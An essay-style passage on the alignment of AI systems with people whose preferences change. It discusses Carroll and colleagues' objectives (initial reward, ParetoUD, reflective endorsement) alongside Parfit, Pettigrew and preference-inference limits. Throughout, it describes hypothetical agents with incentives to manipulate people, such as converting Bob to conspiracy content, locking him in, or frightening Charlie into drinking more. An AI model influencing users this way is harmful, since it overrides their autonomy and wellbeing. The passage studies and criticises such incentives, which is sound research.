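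The choice of objective can reverse which way an agent pushes the same person. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a player comes to enjoy whichever task she does. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys handling onions can enjoy each soup more. Suppose the player starts out enjoying only plates. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until she takes up onions and learns to like them. A robot that maximizes initial reward has an incentive to keep her away from onions in case she starts to like them, even when carrying one would help the team.

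### The would-be poet and lock-in

Initial reward looks like the safest choice, because an agent gains nothing directly by changing preferences that it will never consult. Derek, the would-be poet, shows how it can change them anyway. Once he is a poet, he scores each step −10. Suppose, with the other numbers made up, that the original Derek scores each step of encouragement 10, and that both selves score inaction 0. Over ten steps, the totals are:

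| Policy | Judged by the original Derek | Judged by Derek as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage him at every step | 100 | −80 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Serving Derek's initial preferences therefore turns him into someone who no longer has them, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for him. If he scored life as a poet −1,000 per step, the assistant would still encourage him, because its calculation doesn't include that score.

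Final reward leads to the even stranger plan of encouraging Derek at every step except the last. He then returns to his old ambition just before judging his life, and he approves of it even though he hated living it.

The same objective that changes Derek can also cause lock-in, in which an agent keeps a person in a cognitive state they would otherwise have left. An agent that maximizes initial reward, like a current-reward agent, would keep showing Bob conspiracy content if he was already converted when it started. If he recovered by chance, it would convert him again and ignore his objections. Retraining it regularly might not help, because each time the engineers asked the converted Bob what he wanted, he would ask for more conspiracy content. A therapy chatbot might encourage a user's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them at the start, even if he was about to question them.

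It isn't obvious that the assistant wrongs Derek, since his ambition was to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) distinguishes desires that we want fulfilled only if we still have them from desires without that condition. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to only if he still feels like it then, but a parent's wish for her children to be safe doesn't depend on her continuing to have it.

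We could ask Derek which kind of desire he has, but the model couldn't use his answer because the function $R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ doesn't take his later cognitive state as an input. This means he can't ask for help "as long as I still want it". Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes in the person as well.

### Influence that every self accepts

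A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Inaction always qualifies as unambiguously desirable, because each self only has to rate a policy at least as highly as inaction. ParetoUD therefore selects an unambiguously desirable policy that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

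In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade them to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor considers staying undecided the worst outcome. Persuading Taylor to take up either career satisfies the ParetoUD objective, and doing nothing doesn't. The objective doesn't determine which career the system should recommend.

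If inaction is strictly the best policy for even one self, nothing else can qualify. Natural Bob loses 110 points every time the agent shows him conspiracy content, so ParetoUD leaves him alone. But selves can disagree without ruling everything out. Suppose an assistant can book concerts or hikes for someone who might come to prefer either, with these made-up gains over inaction:

| Policy | Gain for the concert lover | Gain for the hiker |
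|---|---|---|
| Only concerts | +3 | −1 |
| Only hikes | −1 | +3 |
| Half of each | +1 | +1 |

Neither activity qualifies by itself, but the mixture does.

This is an instance of a general condition that doesn't come from the paper. Suppose there are finitely many selves and the agent can randomize between policies. Then some policy makes every self strictly better off than inaction if and only if inaction isn't optimal for any weighted average of the selves' scores. If inaction were optimal for some weighted average, no policy could raise all the scores, because that would raise the average too. Conversely, randomizing makes the set of possible gains convex. If no policy makes every gain positive, a plane separates this set from the points where all gains are positive, and the plane's coefficients give weights for which inaction is optimal.

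A less obvious problem is that the set $\Theta$ includes every cognitive state that *some* policy could produce, even a policy that nobody would use. If a maths tutor could bore a pupil into hating maths, $\Theta$ includes the pupil's maths-hating self, who would object to good lessons as well. An agent with more power to change people therefore has to satisfy more selves. That may be reasonable caution, but it could stop a tutor from giving good lessons because boring ones could have made the pupil hate maths.

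The test can also be too permissive. In another example from the paper, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI system can persuade him to aim for three by making him anxious about dehydration. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he then drinks two. Judged by his original target, drinking two units scores 0 and drinking one scores −1, so he prefers the persuasion. He would also prefer it if he had a higher target, because it brings him closer to that target. The paper therefore lists persuading him as a ParetoUD policy.

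But the anxious Charlie scores his own situation −5. Missing his target by one unit accounts for 1 point, so the other 4 must come from worrying. Each self subtracts the same amount for its own worry whichever policy it is judging, so the worry cancels out of the comparison and the harm of *becoming* anxious is left out. Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any self, but that seems true only if being in a worse state of mind doesn't count as harm. Proving that an agent satisfies ParetoUD wouldn't rule out its frightening people into drinking more water.

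### Acceptable influence without an optimal policy

*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that ParetoUD is conservative. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They also think there may be no definitive notion of optimality when preferences change.

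Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help their friends and pupils in ways that most of us find acceptable, without a theory of what is best for someone who is changing. Societies also hold elections despite proofs that no voting rule has every property we might want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

This is a reasonable hope, though a friend usually has less power to change us than a system that talks to us every day and learns from millions of other users. It also suggests that we might prove something more modest, that an agent never uses certain kinds of influence that people have agreed to forbid. Similarly, we can prove that a voting rule never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate, without proving that the rule is the best one. Somebody would have to list the forbidden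 kinds of influence, and the proof would cover only those.

### Whose preferences count when a self changes

Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate and wants to give it to the peasants. He worries that he will become conservative with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. She promises not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. Parfit thinks that when he does ask, she may reasonably feel bound to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from the promise.

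This relies on Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, and that this connection comes in degrees. On this view, an agent that transforms Bob does something a little like replacing him, so influenced Bob's gratitude doesn't show that natural Bob came to no harm. The assistant could also have reason to refuse Alice's order. But the same argument seems to count against changes we welcome. A man who has recovered from addiction may have little in common with his former self, yet few people would let the addict's objections settle whether the treatment was good for him.

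Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, whose preferences can be combined by giving each a weight. Suppose we give natural Bob a weight of $w$ and the other possible Bob a weight of $1-w$. A step of inaction then scores $10w - 100(1-w)$, and a step of conspiracy content scores $-100w + 100(1-w)$. Inaction scores higher if $w$ is above about 65%.

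We could reach a different verdict about tired Diana by giving her a lower weight, but then the choice of weights would determine the verdict. The calculation also assumes that both selves use the same scale. And if a self counted for more the longer it lasted, an agent could change the result by creating a contented self early.

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) discuss the standard that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard becomes unclear when the nudge changes the person doing the judging. A couple might be glad they had a child if they had one, and equally glad of their freedom if they didn't. A nudge in either direction would then meet the standard. The standard would still rule out changes that people regret, but it can't determine which of two lives is better if people would be glad of whichever one they led.

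In her work on legitimate value change, Nora Ammann considers how a change comes about as well as who approves of it. Roughly, she counts a change as legitimate to the extent that the person takes an active part in it and can question or redirect it. Someone who takes a music course in the hope of learning to love opera meets this standard, but someone whose feed gradually draws him into conspiracy theories without his noticing does not.

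This account fits ordinary judgements about teaching and therapy better than the others do. However, a DR-MDP records only the probability of each change, so a proof would need a model that also records how the change happens. The account also has difficulty with small children, who acquire their first values before they can question any.

People can also feel in control when they aren't. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue from psychology and neuroscience that the sense of control can be manipulated. In their simulations, an AI system that could affect people's values changed their goals drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. They propose that AI systems treat preserving people's long-term agency as a separate goal, and that the systems increasingly assess that agency themselves. This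 avoids relying on the judgement of a manipulated person, but somebody still has to check the system's assessment.

### Endorsing a change because of the change

*Constructive Alignment* includes a condition called reflective endorsement, which asks the person at the end. If $\tau$ is everything that happened and $\theta_T$ is the person's final preferences, the condition is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

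$D_{\text{refl}}$ measures the person's dissatisfaction, which is high if they would now prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the amount of dissatisfaction designers tolerate.

The paper doesn't test this on someone whose endorsement is a product of the influence, but Bob provides a simple case. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction as the number of points by which events fell short of the best possible history, as Bob's final self scores it. Over ten steps, the results are:

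| What the agent does | Bob at the end | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Natural | 0 |
| Shows conspiracy content from the start | Influenced | 0 |
| Waits five steps, then shows it | Influenced | 1,000 |

Influencing Bob immediately passes the test as easily as leaving him alone. An agent that delays influencing him does worst, because Bob, once influenced, objects to the five steps he spent without the content.

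The verdict also depends on when we ask the person. Someone who gives up smoking may regret it after two weeks but be glad after two years. The paper mentions requiring endorsement over a longer window instead. If the window included the beginning, natural Bob could object to his conversion, but a pupil who never wanted to learn algebra could also object to his lessons.

Kanwal and Tran combine this condition with others. An influence budget might stop Bob from changing so much. Epistemic integrity requires that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape his preferences, and conspiracy content probably would increase them. But in that case the false beliefs rule out the conversion, and Bob's endorsement makes no difference.

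Endorsement matters more when no false beliefs are involved. Suppose a feed slowly turns an amateur cellist into a contented mobile game enthusiast. If he feels no inner conflict and the budget allows a change of that size, the remaining test is whether he endorses the change, and he does. Kanwal and Tran accept that deciding which changes are improvements requires further normative commitments.

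### What behaviour can reveal

Applying any of these standards requires knowing what people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't tell us. What someone does depends on their reward function and on how well or badly they pursue it. Without an assumption about one, we can't infer the other. If a man clicks on every conspiracy video he sees, all of these explanations predict his clicks perfectly:

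| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To watch conspiracy videos | He always picks the best option |
| To avoid conspiracy videos | He always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | He clicks out of fixed habit |

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations like these can be at least as simple as the true one. Assuming that people are rational doesn't solve it either. As Carroll and colleagues note, a program that makes this assumption may infer that a bad chess player is trying to lose.

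The same ambiguity affects changes in behaviour, as with the reader who starts clicking on more political headlines. People still work out what others want, largely by assuming that other minds resemble their own. A proof can use the same assumption, but only as a premise, because no amount of behavioural data can establish it.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows what can follow from such an assumption. In its model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to watch a video, an impulsive part decides for how long, and the algorithm maximizes watch time. Suppose, for illustration, that the user watches a tempting video for 10 minutes on average once she starts it, and a worthwhile one for 4. To make tempting videos yield less watch time than worthwhile ones, she has to refuse them more than 60% of the time, giving up whatever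 enjoyment they would have brought.

Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. Letting users signal their disinterest with an extra click can greatly reduce the foresight they need. We can use the model to infer what the user truly wants only because it treats her refusals, but not her viewing times, as deliberate.

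A further difficulty is that people may still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how much a program can infer about such a person. Their no-regret learner has an average regret that shrinks towards zero, and their noisy learner comes to choose each option with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$. The results are:

| What the program must infer | No-regret learner | Noisy learner |
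|---|---|---|
| Her best option | Guarantee | Conjectured bound |
| How often a noisy chooser with her values would pick each option | Impossible | Conjectured bound |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Guarantee |

When a no-regret learner makes each choice by picking from a list, a program can guarantee a limit on its error about her favourite option by always guessing the one she chose last. If her total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the program's total error is at most $1 + f(T)$, because it repeats her mistakes one step later and may make one extra mistake at the start.

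Her other values are harder to infer because she may settle on thrillers whether she likes comedies almost as much or hardly at all. For any method of inferring these values, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices. This is a serious problem for bounded-effect claims about a person's whole set of preferences, because an agent could destroy her liking for comedies and her choices might never show it.

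A noisy learner reveals more, because how often she chooses each option depends on how much she likes it. If she picks thrillers three times as often as comedies, the difference in value is $(\ln 3)/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. The difference is 1.1 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.11 if $\beta = 10$, so the program has to know $\beta$ to calculate it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the program can't learn $\beta$ from her behaviour alone.

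Both kinds of learner also have a true reward function that never changes. Under this model, a viewer who moves from thrillers to comedies is discovering a taste she had all along. If the feed had actually given her a new taste, she could make the same choices, and the program would conclude that the feed had helped her find out what she liked.
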